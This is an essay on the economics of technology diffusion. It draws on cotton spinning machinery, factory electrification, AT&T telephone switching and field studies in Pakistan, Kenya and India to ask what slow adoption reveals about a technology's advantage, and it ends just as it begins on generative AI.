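Saxonhouse and Wright (1984), in *New Evidence on the Stubborn English Mule and the Cotton Industry, 1878-1920*, examined the order records of six British makers of textile machinery. The orders often give the fineness of yarn and type of cotton for which the buyer wanted the machine. The archived dataset, ICPSR's *Cotton Spinning Machinery Orders, British Textile Machinery Firms, 1878-1933*, covers roughly 90 per cent of world trade in these machines. British firms were selling rings all over the world, so Lancashire's mill owners very likely knew about them and could buy them.

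Saxonhouse and Wright describe the British commitment to mules as "overwhelming" and doubt both earlier explanations. Japanese spinning firms were also separate from weaving firms, but they bought rings, while Russian and Canadian firms that both spun and wove went on buying mules. British manufacturers also sold ring frames that wound yarn onto light paper tubes, which should have solved the transport problem, yet few Lancashire mills wanted them. Contrary to Sandberg, Saxonhouse and Wright found that mills in India and Russia used both machines but did not reserve the mule for finer yarn.

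One proposed explanation is that the choice between rings and mules depended mainly on cotton, because the mule could make good yarn from poor fibres and Lancashire spinners could save money by shopping around in the huge Liverpool market. Leunig tested this in *Can Profitable Arbitrage Opportunities in the Raw Cotton Market* with newly assembled prices and found that the possible savings were small.

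A later article, *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms* (Saxonhouse and Wright, 2010), describes the two machines as rivals that both kept improving for decades. British mule spinners were the most skilled in the world, so the mule was a better machine in Lancashire than elsewhere. The ring spread as engineers became better at controlling the fibres. A forecaster who treats the mule of 1913 as unchanged since 1779 would therefore underestimate the competition the ring faced.

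### Leunig's test

Leunig noticed that spinners close to weavers could avoid long-distance transport without owning any looms. In Blackburn, every specialised spinning mill he could map had more than twenty weaving mills within half a mile. Oldham, by contrast, spun about 23 times as much yarn as its looms could use. He used a 1906 government survey to separate districts like these, then estimated how often their mills chose rings when buying spindles for coarse yarn between 1880 and 1906.

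| Buyers | Had to send yarn far? | Could introduce rings and automatic looms together? | Rings' share of new coarse spindles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that spun and wove | No | Yes | 75% |
| Mills in districts with enough looms | No | Mostly not | 71% |
| Mills in Oldham | Yes | Mostly not | 18% |

The first two groups made almost the same choices, so the difficulty of coordinating with weavers cannot have mattered much. The large gap between the second and third groups suggests that transport mattered, as Lazonick had argued, but only for mills far from looms.

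About half of the second group's capacity belonged to firms that also wove, so the group does not consist only of specialised mills. If the firms that also wove chose rings 75 per cent of the time, the specialised mills must have chosen them about 67 per cent of the time, still far above Oldham's rate. Leunig also had to estimate the purchases by assuming that a mule lasted fifty years. When he applied his rates to the whole industry, rings made up 27.4 per cent of new capacity, close to the 25.7 per cent he derived from the machine orders and the 1907 census.

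He found that even firms with their own looms rarely used rings for weft, since they would have had to rewind the yarn to fit the shuttle. Mills therefore sent ring warp, not ring weft, over long distances, and the beams that held it raised transport costs by 24 to 115 per cent rather than fivefold. This helps explain why few mills used paper tubes.

Leunig calculates that without any extra transport cost, Lancashire would have used 3.5 million fewer mule spindles, a reduction of only 8 per cent. Demand mattered much more. Between 42 and 53 per cent of Lancashire's production was finer than count 40, depending on the source, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. Lancashire also exported a good deal of yarn, for which light packages were an advantage. Most of the surviving mules did work for which rings offered no profit, so their survival is weak evidence of how good rings were for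 coarse warp.

### Why new purchases are better evidence than old machines

In the districts with enough looms, rings made up 71 per cent of new coarse spindles but only about 39 per cent of coarse capacity in 1906. These mills preferred rings when they bought new spindles, even though most of their capacity was still in mules, so the machines in use are a poor guide to their preference.

The stock of spindles changes slowly even if every buyer chooses rings. Suppose that mules last fifty years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that from now on every new spindle is a ring. In an industry that isn't growing, rings will make up 40 per cent of the stock after twenty years. If the industry doubles in size over those years, they will make up 70 per cent, although buyers make the same choice in both cases. Faster growth explains some of the difference between the United States and Britain.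 American mills used 2.9 times as much cotton in 1914 as in 1885, and British mills only 1.6 times as much.

New purchases avoid most of this problem, because a buyer has to pay the full cost of either machine. Between 1907 and 1913 British mills added a net 2.1 million ring spindles and 1.5 million mule spindles, so rings accounted for 58 per cent of the growth in spindles although they were less than a fifth of the stock. Buyers still have to be separated by what they make, because the national average combines a strong preference for rings in coarse warp with a strong preference for mules in fine yarn. Rings were only about 4 per cent of the new capacity for yarn above count 40.

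Purchases can also understate how good a new machine is if the old method becomes cheaper in response, as horses did when tractors arrived. Leunig suggests that the mule spinners' moderate wages helped keep weft spinning on the mule. If they had demanded American pay, more British owners would have bought rings, though the ring would have been no better.

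## Electric motors in factories and automatic telephone exchanges

A Lancashire mill that bought ring frames could expect most of the benefit from the machines themselves, but an American factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor in 1890 gained very little. The large gains came only when manufacturers rebuilt their factories around electric power, so electrification has become the standard example of a large advantage that arrived late. Automatic switching was similarly delayed at the telephone company AT&T. A machine that could connect calls existed by 1889, but the company replaced its last local operators only in 1978.

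### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) uses engineers' reports of the time to reconstruct the change. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

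Early buyers of electric motors kept their existing drive shafts and changed only what turned them. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms. The mill got its power by wire from a dam upriver, but work on its floors did not change.

In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft that powered a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting by 1892. One department could work at night while the rest of the plant was shut down, and buildings no longer had to follow the line of a central shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power by belts from a single engine.

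Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could travel where belts had been in the way. Factories became cleaner and brighter. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building.

The drawback was the cost of the motors. Each one had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. If ten machines need up to five horsepower each but rarely work hard at the same moment, a single ten-horsepower motor may be enough for the group, while separate motors would total 50 horsepower.

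### Was the early motor only slightly better?

Simply replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor was hardly an improvement, and in many factories it would have made things worse. By 1891 engineers had found that electricity was usually cheaper for factories that needed little power, but that steam was still cheaper for large ones. Group drive later cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent in typical cases. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving lowered total costs by at most 0.75 per cent. A forecaster who inferred from slow sales in the 1890s that the motor had only a small advantage as a substitute for steam would have been right.

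The gains from reorganising production were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. A factory that makes 25 per cent more in this way lowers its labour and capital costs per unit by a fifth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports come from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. But even a 5 per cent increase in output would have been worth far more than the coal.

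This advantage cannot be cleanly divided between the motor and the new factory. The table shows why, using invented costs for making one batch of goods.

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and shafts | $100 | $104 |
| Electric motors | $99 | $80 |

Motors alone save this factory $1. The new layout alone raises its costs by $4, because the belts have to follow a more complicated route. Together they save $20. We can't divide the $20 between them, since almost all of it disappears if either is missing, but we can say when the gain arrives. The motor is worth $1 until somebody works out the new layout, and $20 afterwards. Measured by value, inventing the motor was a small step, and the large gain came later, when it was combined with the new layout.

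### Why the new factory took so long

Some of the delay came from the need for further invention, as with tractors. Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and simpler than the earlier kind, went on sale in 1892, but their speed was hard to vary. Machine tools still had pulleys for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive, and one engineer argued that machine tools needed a "complete re-design". A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

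Electricity also had to become cheaper and easier to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. Utilities then built larger stations with steam turbines, and by 1919 they supplied the power for 57 per cent of factory motor capacity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, date the real momentum of electrification to the years after 1914–17, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Rates fell partly for political reasons, because utilities had escaped regulation by town governments and could attract capital for regional networks.

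Late invention cannot be the whole explanation, however, because some manufacturers were already reporting large gains in 1901. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Salter's rule applies here to whole plants. A Lancashire owner could scrap a room of mules, but a manufacturer who wanted the full benefit of unit drive might have to give up a multi-storey building whose walls and ceilings were built to hold up shafts. Devine notes that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power than with firms putting up new buildings.

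Lack of knowledge probably slowed adoption too. Installing separate motors did not automatically raise a factory's output, because somebody had to work out how to use them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. It would hardly have paid for this if its customers had already known what to do.

### What the share of horsepower measures

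David (1990) made the slow spread of the electric motor famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He points out that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light. Motors took roughly another two decades to reach half of factory power. He suggests that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!"

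Devine's figures show how the motor's share compares with productivity in manufacturing.

| Year | Motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The share of power is a poor guide to how many factories had changed their methods. The 53 per cent figure for 1919 includes motors that turned long line shafts or groups of machines, and Devine concludes that unit drive did not become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War. Some owners never adopted unit drive. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

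The figures for the 1920s err in the opposite direction, overstating how many factories had switched to motors. If one of two identical factories has a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other has separate motors that total 500 horsepower, motors make up 83 per cent of the horsepower, although only half the factories use them. Some of the rise from 53 to 78 per cent must therefore have come from the extra motors that unit drive required, rather than from more factories giving up steam.

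### The surge of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers raised their output by 64 per cent with about 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. David and Wright calculate that output relative to labour and capital combined grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. The total increase of 76 per cent over the decade would have taken about 57 years at 1 per cent a year.

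This was a sharp economic break, and it came some forty years after the first factory motors. Slow diffusion does not guarantee gradual economic change. A technology that has been spreading for decades with little visible effect can transform an industry within ten years if several complementary inventions become available at about the same time.

David and Wright build on David's earlier article to connect the surge with electrification. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this relationship grew stronger during the decade.

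But they consider a purely technological explanation inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. Investment was booming, so firms could build new plants instead of adding motors to old ones, and Henry Ford's assembly methods were spreading. The evidence supports crediting electrification with a large share of the 76 per cent, but not all of it.

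### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also have missed some of the earlier gains. Firms that adopt a major technology have to spend time and money on new methods, training and organisation, and statisticians do not count most of what this spending produces. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this problem the productivity J-curve. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe the result as a delay in measured productivity followed by a take-off.

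Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to work on a new layout. Statisticians still count 100 workers but only 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. Then the factory starts making 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, but the true increase over the original 100 units is at most 20 per cent. It is smaller if we treat the 20 units the firm gave up as an investment in the layout. If the firm needs four units a year to cover interest and wear on that investment, the real gain is 16 units a year. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the firm is investing and too high once the new layout is in use, so a graph of it dips and then climbs like the letter J.

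Output per unit of capital in American factories roughly followed this shape, falling from 70 in 1899 to 49 in 1919 and recovering to 75 in 1929. However, it had already fallen from 100 to 70 between 1879 and 1899, when factories had very few motors. Something other than unmeasured investment in electrification must have caused that earlier decline, and the same cause may have persisted after 1899.

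The J-curve also explains more about measurement than about adoption. An owner who expects a new layout to pay for itself has reason to build it whatever the national statistics show. But the same measurement problem can affect a firm's own accounts, which record the lost output immediately and usually put no value on a better-organised factory. A manager who judged electrification by its first two years might have abandoned a good investment.

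### What manufacturers would have lost by switching

Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, attribute the delay to how much manufacturers had learned about their old factories. In their model, an owner builds a plant to the best design of the day and can adopt a later design only by closing that plant and building another. Managers and workers gradually learn to run each plant better, and they lose this knowledge when it closes. Suppose a steam-powered plant made 100 units a day when it opened and makes 150 now. A new electric plant would make 120 on its first day. The electric design is 20 per cent better, but an owner who switches loses 30 units a day at first and may wait years for the new plant to reach 150.

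Learning is hard to observe, so Atkeson and Kehoe infer it from the size of plants. In their model, a plant that becomes more productive takes on workers and equipment until its output per worker is no higher than elsewhere. Its size relative to the average is

n = A / Ā

where A is the plant's own productivity and Ā is the average for all plants. In American data for 1988, 20-year-old plants as a group employed more than seven times as many people as brand-new ones. Atkeson and Kehoe conclude that learning is substantial and lasts at least twenty years.

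In the model, designs suddenly begin to improve faster in 1869, which eventually raises growth in output per hour from 1.6 to 3.3 per cent a year. The speed of the transition depends almost entirely on learning.

| Assumption about learning | Years until new designs produce half of output | Years until productivity growth rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the size of plants | 46 | 50 |
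| Taken from earlier studies of output per worker | 6 | 8 |
| None on average | 4 | 5 |

The model's 46 years are close to the 50 that electric motors took to supply half of factory power, but only if we start counting in 1869, which is too early. Motors of more than one horsepower were not reliable until 1885, so the actual delay was about 34 years. The growth of steam power up to 1899 is also less puzzling than it looks in the model, because factory owners had no practical electric alternative for about half of the time between 1869 and 1899. Atkeson and Kehoe accept that the start date is somewhat arbitrary, so they also compare the time motors took to go from 5 to 50 per cent of factory power, which was 19 years in the model and about 20 in reality. This is a better test, and the model does well on it, although it uses data from plants in 1988 to describe learning a century earlier.

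In the model, the rate of improvement jumps but the level of technology does not, and this is the model's most important feature for forecasters. An extra 1.7 percentage points of growth a year makes little difference at first but adds up to about 40 per cent after twenty years. So the model shows that diffusion can be slow after a sudden acceleration, which is different from showing that it can be slow after a sudden jump in the level of technology.

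In the model's slow-growing economy before the change, accumulated knowledge made the average plant 2.23 times as productive as a new plant with the latest design. This suggests that if a new design had suddenly more than doubled what a plant could produce on its first day, the average owner would have had good reason to switch at once. Slow diffusion in such an economy is therefore evidence against a leap of that size, but not against one of 50 per cent.

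Owners would have had less to lose where technology was already improving quickly. When Atkeson and Kehoe set the earlier growth rate at 3.5 per cent, accumulated knowledge was worth only 17 per cent, and the share of output from old technologies fell from 97 to 1 per cent within thirty years. In such an industry, a long delay would be better evidence that the new method offered only a small gain. Atkeson and Kehoe conclude that electrification is not a general guide to how long a technological revolution takes.

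### AT&T and the telephone operators

Thousands of manufacturers had to decide whether to electrify, and some may have lacked the knowledge or money to do so. By contrast, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company from the 1880s to the 1980s, had enormous scale, capable managers, access to capital and a thorough knowledge of automatic switching, which is why Feigenbaum and Gross chose to study it. It also made its own equipment, so it did not depend on an outside supplier. Yet it took most of a century to replace the operators who connected calls by hand.

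Mechanical switching dates from March 1889. AT&T was testing automatic equipment in the 1900s, but installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that between 1920 and 1940 the company replaced operators with machines in over half of the national network. The last exchange to automate, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did so in June 1978.

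Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to how many other activities depended on the operators. Manual switching had shaped AT&T's equipment, prices, accounting, billing and relations with customers. Dialling required a different telephone in the customer's home, for example, and AT&T still had to bill calls that no operator had handled. The company began to automate only after it had adapted the machines and the business to work together. The switches were also improving during these thirty years, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the organisation and how much from the technology.

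The long delay after 1919 had a different cause. Automatic switching was valuable in large cities but of little use in small towns. The number of possible connections between n telephones is n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for a hundred telephones and about five billion for a hundred thousand. As cities grew, manual exchanges needed more and more operators and the service got worse. Automatic switching slowed the resulting growth in costs. Much of the population lived in places with small exchanges, which AT&T converted as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War interrupted the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross judge that both were too short to explain the delay.

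This is a threshold model within a single firm, with exchanges in place of farms. The island exchange of 1978 is poor evidence of the value of automatic switching in New York, just as the last foot gin is poor evidence of the value of Whitney's machine for upland cotton. The figure of ninety years from invention to completion is accurate but misleading, because AT&T mechanised more than half the network within two decades of starting.

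The early delay is a bigger problem for the forecaster. AT&T knew about automatic switching in 1910 and could afford it, so a forecaster could conclude that it was not much better than operators. Given how the company worked at the time, that may well have been correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that the advantage would stay small. When a company knows about a technology and can afford it, slow adoption does not rule out a large gain that depends on complementary changes, even if the company controls everything that has to change.

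AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay. Regulators limited the return the company could earn on its capital, so investment in expensive equipment gave it a reason to ask for higher rates. If its profit margins were fixed, it could increase profits only by serving more customers, and manual switchboards made that harder. Their argument is plausible, but they studied only one firm, so they cannot show how quickly a company with strong competitors would have automated.

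Many inventions need no such reorganisation. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without major changes in medical practice. Barcode scanners, which shops began to adopt in the 1970s, were more like the telephone switch. A scanner alone could speed up a checkout, but to get the full benefit, a shop also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packages.

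## Field studies of footballs in Pakistan and maize in Kenya

Economists who study producers today can directly measure how much they would gain by switching to a new technology, and can sometimes remove an obstacle to see whether adoption rises. Historians of the cotton gin or the ring frame have to infer the gains and obstacles from incomplete records. Two field studies support opposite readings of slow adoption. In Sialkot, Pakistan, most football makers did not use a tool that would have raised their profits. In Kenya, many farmers who did not plant high-yielding maize seem to have had good reasons.

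### A die that wasted less material

Firms in Sialkot make about 30 million footballs a year. The standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a worker cuts from a sheet of artificial leather by pressing a metal die through it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutters waste only about 8 per cent of a sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent.

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, tested a new die that packs the pentagons more tightly. One of the researchers had noticed the pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory. With the new die, a cutter could get about 272 pentagons from a sheet, up from about 250.

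The die lowered the material cost of each pentagon by 6.76 per cent at the median firm. The sheet makes up about 46 per cent of the cost of a ball, and pentagons use about a third of the sheet, so the die lowered the cost of a ball by about 1 per cent (0.0676 × 0.46 × 0.33), or about two cents on a cheap promotional ball that cost $2.11 to make. Even if the firm paid its cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons, it saved 0.82 per cent. Profit margins were only about 8 per cent, so this saving would have raised the median firm's profits by about a tenth, or $413 a month. A firm that had to buy the die and adapt its other equipment would typically have recovered the cost in 43 days.

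In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it. They expected these firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the city's largest firms, which had received nothing from the researchers, was also using it and eventually bought 40 dies, strong evidence that the die worked.

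That firm paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus, while more than 90 per cent of firms paid by the piece. In later tests, cutters took 27 per cent longer to cut a sheet with the new die. Because each sheet yielded more pentagons, the time per pentagon rose by only about 17 per cent. If the piece rate had stayed the same, a cutter would have earned about 15 per cent less per hour spent on pentagons, and the owner would have kept the whole saving on material.

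When the researchers asked firms why they had not adopted the die, 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Some cutters also misled their employers. One privately told the survey team that he could get 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, then told the owner he could get only 2 to 4. The owner asked to watch him cut a sheet, and the firm later adopted the die.

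### Paying the workers to demonstrate it

In September 2013 Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At 15 of them, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, if they could show the owner that they had mastered the new die. The other 16 firms got only a reminder and an offer of another demonstration.

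Each group included 13 firms that were not yet using the die. Within six months, five firms in the payment group and none in the other group had adopted it, though one in the other group did so later. These are small numbers, but the difference after six months was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level in a test designed for small samples. After a year it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

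Covering part of the cost of switching probably explains only a small part of the payments' effect. Atkin and colleagues estimate that a subsidy of the same size would have raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with the 32 points they observed. A subsidy could explain most of the effect only if owners had thought the die had about a 1 per cent chance of working, which is hard to believe after a demonstration. The reminder alone cannot explain the effect, because both groups received it.

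This is strong evidence that many firms had left a real advantage unused. The usual good reasons to delay do not apply, since the die was free to these firms, suited almost all of them, and required little change to the rest of production. The researchers had measured the saving and shown owners how the die worked. But many owners did not believe them, and the cutters who could have confirmed the benefit had a reason to deny it.

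Owners may have had good reason to listen to their cutters. A cutter on piece rates has an incentive to recommend faster tools and warn against slower ones, so his advice is usually useful, except when a slower tool saves material. Owners could have changed how they paid, but pay in Sialkot rarely changed. Ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's rate alone for 13 months, during which prices rose by 8.4 per cent. Some owners feared that workers paid extra to use the die would expect similar payments in future.

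In 1994 firms began using an earlier die that cut two pentagons at once instead of one. All 14 owners who could recall how fast they adopted it said they had done so within six months, and almost none remembered any resistance. That die saved only cutting time, and cutters' wages are less than 1 per cent of the cost of a ball, so it can hardly have saved owners much more than the new die. A forecaster who ranked the two dies by speed of adoption would have concluded that the 1994 die was far more valuable to the firms.

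The same forecaster would have been right, however, to infer from the new die's slow spread that it was a modest improvement, since it saved about 1 per cent. It would have been wrong to conclude that the firms had nothing to gain.

### Why some Kenyan farmers did without hybrid maize

Hybrid maize is bred by crossing different parent lines. Kenyan farmers have been able to buy it since the 1960s, but they need new seed every season because replanted seed loses most of the advantage. In trials at research stations, hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40 to 100 per cent. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) examines why many farmers nevertheless planted ordinary maize.

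She used surveys of about 1,200 households between 1997 and 2004. The overall share planting hybrid maize hardly changed, but at least 30 per cent of households switched into or out of it. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because about 90 per cent had planted hybrid at some point and had first tried it some 19 years earlier on average.

Simple estimates of the benefit of hybrid maize vary widely. Households that planted it had yields 54 to 100 per cent higher than those that did not, but they may have had better land or been better farmers. Comparing the same household in different years removes that problem and gives a gain of only about 9 per cent. But this comparison relies on households that switched, which may have had the least to gain. Estimates based on how far farmers lived from a supplier give gains of 150 to 200 per cent, probably because they reflect the remote farmers for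 whom distance determined whether they planted hybrid maize.

Suri therefore allows the benefit to differ between farmers. In simplified form, her model is

log yield = a + θ + (β + φθ) × h + other terms

where h is 1 if the farmer plants hybrid and 0 if not, and θ (theta) measures the farmer's productivity with ordinary seed, apart from advantages that apply equally to both kinds. The average return to hybrid is β (beta), and φ (phi) describes how the return changes with θ. If β were 0.6 and φ were −1, for example, a farmer with a θ of 0.6 would gain nothing from hybrid, while one with a θ of −0.4 would have a return of 1. The other terms include fertiliser, labour and rainfall.

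Nobody can observe what the same field would have produced with the other seed in the same season, so Suri infers θ from farmers' choices over time. Two survey years divide households into four groups: those that planted hybrid seed in both years, in neither, only in the first or only in the second. If yields in each year differ between these groups, the differences provide enough equations to estimate β, φ and the average θ for each group. A fuller version also accounts for how much fertiliser each household used.

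The model estimates the return for each type of farmer rather than measuring it on each farm. The estimates are least reliable for farmers who never planted hybrid maize in the survey years, because the model infers their return from the pattern among all the other farmers.

Suri estimates an average return of 60 per cent before the cost of obtaining the seed, with large differences between groups.

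| What the household planted | Estimated return before access costs | Suri's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid every time | High, but below 150% | The gain exceeded the cost |
| Sometimes hybrid, sometimes ordinary seed | About zero | Small changes in cost or supply tipped the decision |
| Ordinary seed every time | About 150% | High costs of getting seed and fertiliser |

The last group was small. Suri argues that these farmers did not plant hybrid seed, despite the high return they would have earned, because they lived further from roads and suppliers. Hybrid seed cost the same everywhere in Kenya, so sellers could not charge more in remote places and had little reason to open shops there.

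A high percentage return can be a small amount of money if the harvest is poor. Suppose a remote farmer grows $40 worth of ordinary maize, and hybrid seed would add 150 per cent, or $60. If seed and fertiliser cost $35, and fetching them costs another $30 in transport and lost work, the farmer loses $5 by switching. A farmer near a shop who grows $100 worth of maize might gain only 70 per cent, or $70, but would spend $35 on supplies and $5 fetching them, and so make $30 by switching.

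Suri concludes that most farmers were making sensible decisions. Her study therefore supports the forecaster's assumption that people who do not adopt a technology have little to gain from it, once we count all their costs. But the average return was still high, and the remote farmers' choices would be a poor guide to how well the seed grew. A new road or a nearby shop could have made hybrid seed worthwhile for them even if the seed itself had not improved.

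### Doubts about the Kenyan explanation

Distance is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Suri shows that households with higher estimated returns tended to live further from services, but she does not calculate what each household would have had to pay to obtain hybrid seed. In 1997 households that planted hybrid lived an average of 4.9 kilometres from the nearest fertiliser seller, and those that did not lived 9.3 kilometres away. By 2004 the average for households not planting hybrid had fallen to 5.1 kilometres. If distance had been the main obstacle, we might have expected the overall share of households planting hybrid to rise.

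*Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* reports other surveys in which both yields and hybrid use increased, contrary to claims of stagnation. It also notes that Kenya's first hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt in the 1930s and 1940s. Fast early adoption is consistent with Suri's account if hybrid maize was worthwhile for many farmers from the start.

Suri's model also assumes that farmers know their own returns, and that whatever makes them switch seed does not otherwise affect their yields. Deaths in a household could violate the second assumption by reducing both its labour and its money for seed. Her results are more consistent when she leaves out two of the 22 districts because many adults there had died, so the results describe the other 20 better.

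She finds little evidence that lack of credit was the obstacle. In 2004, 41 per cent of households tried to borrow and 83 per cent of those succeeded. But she acknowledges that farmers who expected a refusal might not have applied.

There is also evidence of friction in Kenyan farming. Suri cites experiments by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who found high average returns to fertiliser in western Kenya. Letting farmers commit to buying it just after the harvest, rather than waiting until planting, raised adoption about as much as halving the price. This suggests that some farmers wanted fertiliser but had trouble saving the money for it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all non-users had nothing to gain.

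### Management practices in Indian textile plants

Large firms can also leave substantial gains unused. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants in India and compared them with other plants. According to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, the trial covered 17 textile firms between 2008 and 2011. The firms were large, with several plants, whereas the median football maker in Sialkot had about 25 employees.

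The consultants recommended practices such as daily meetings about quality, formal monitoring of production and clearly defined responsibilities. Plants that received help introducing them raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects fell by about a third, inventories fell by about a sixth, and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at half the usual rates, so it would probably have paid for itself within a year even at full price. Within three years, the firms that received the consulting had opened more plants.

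Bloom and colleagues think firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. According to *Does Management Matter?*, an NBER summary of the research, firms had often not heard of the practices or did not see how they would help. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms out, because better-managed rivals could not easily expand without more time from managers.

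However, the comparison plants, which received a diagnosis of their problems but no help in fixing them, typically did not adopt the more complex practices. The advantage therefore depended partly on skills the firms lacked. In Sialkot, by contrast, almost any cutter could learn to use the new die within a few sheets.

### Would a much larger gain have overcome the obstacles?

None of these studies tests an advantage of ten times or more. The die saved about 1 per cent of costs, the management practices raised productivity by 17 per cent, and even the highest estimated return to hybrid maize was about 150 per cent before access costs. We cannot assume that the obstacles that blocked these gains would also block a much larger one.

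A larger gain would probably have helped adoption in Sialkot. Atkin and colleagues' model implies that an owner will change how workers are paid if the expected benefit of the new technology exceeds the cost of changing the contract. At an interest rate of 25 per cent a year, the highest that firms reported, the median saving of $413 a month is worth about $22,000 today if it continues indefinitely. An owner who thought the die had a 5 per cent chance of working would expect a benefit of $1,100, and would not change the pay scheme if doing so caused $2,000 worth of trouble. If the die saved ten times as much, the expected benefit would be $11,000 and the owner would have good reason to try it.

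A saving that large would also be hard for cutters to hide, and a firm that achieved it could undercut its rivals. An owner might find a promise of enormous savings less credible, but a single test could show whether it was true. Disputes over pay therefore better explain why firms ignore a 1 per cent saving than why they would ignore a tenfold gain.

A larger gain does less to speed adoption when people cannot obtain or use the technology. A Kenyan farmer cannot plant seed that the nearest shop does not stock, whatever its yield. A larger potential profit gives a textile firm that lacks the skill to reorganise its plants more reason to hire someone who can, but the firm may still not reorganise much sooner. The Indian textile firms had far more to gain than the football makers and still had not acted, which is some evidence that a larger gain does not overcome every obstacle. But the two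 groups faced different obstacles, so we cannot infer from the comparison what would have happened if either had stood to gain ten times as much.

The length of the delay also matters. The Sialkot experiments covered about two and a half years, and Atkin and colleagues would expect all firms to adopt a beneficial die eventually. A conflict over piece rates can explain why a firm ignores a useful tool for a year or two, but it could explain a sixty-year delay only if it lasted through many changes of owners, workers and contracts. In Kenya, where hybrid maize had been available for decades, high costs and low returns explain more of the remaining non-use than unfamiliarity does.

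## Generative AI in firms since 2022

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and firms are still working out how to use it. Nobody can yet measure its full advantage the way Atkin and colleagues measured the saving from a football die. Forecasters disagree about what the pace of adoption means. Some think firms will take decades to benefit, however good AI becomes, because they have to reorganise. Others think most firms make little use of AI because it cannot yet do much for them, and that a better version would spread very fast.

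### The case for decades

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology and expect its economic effects to take decades.

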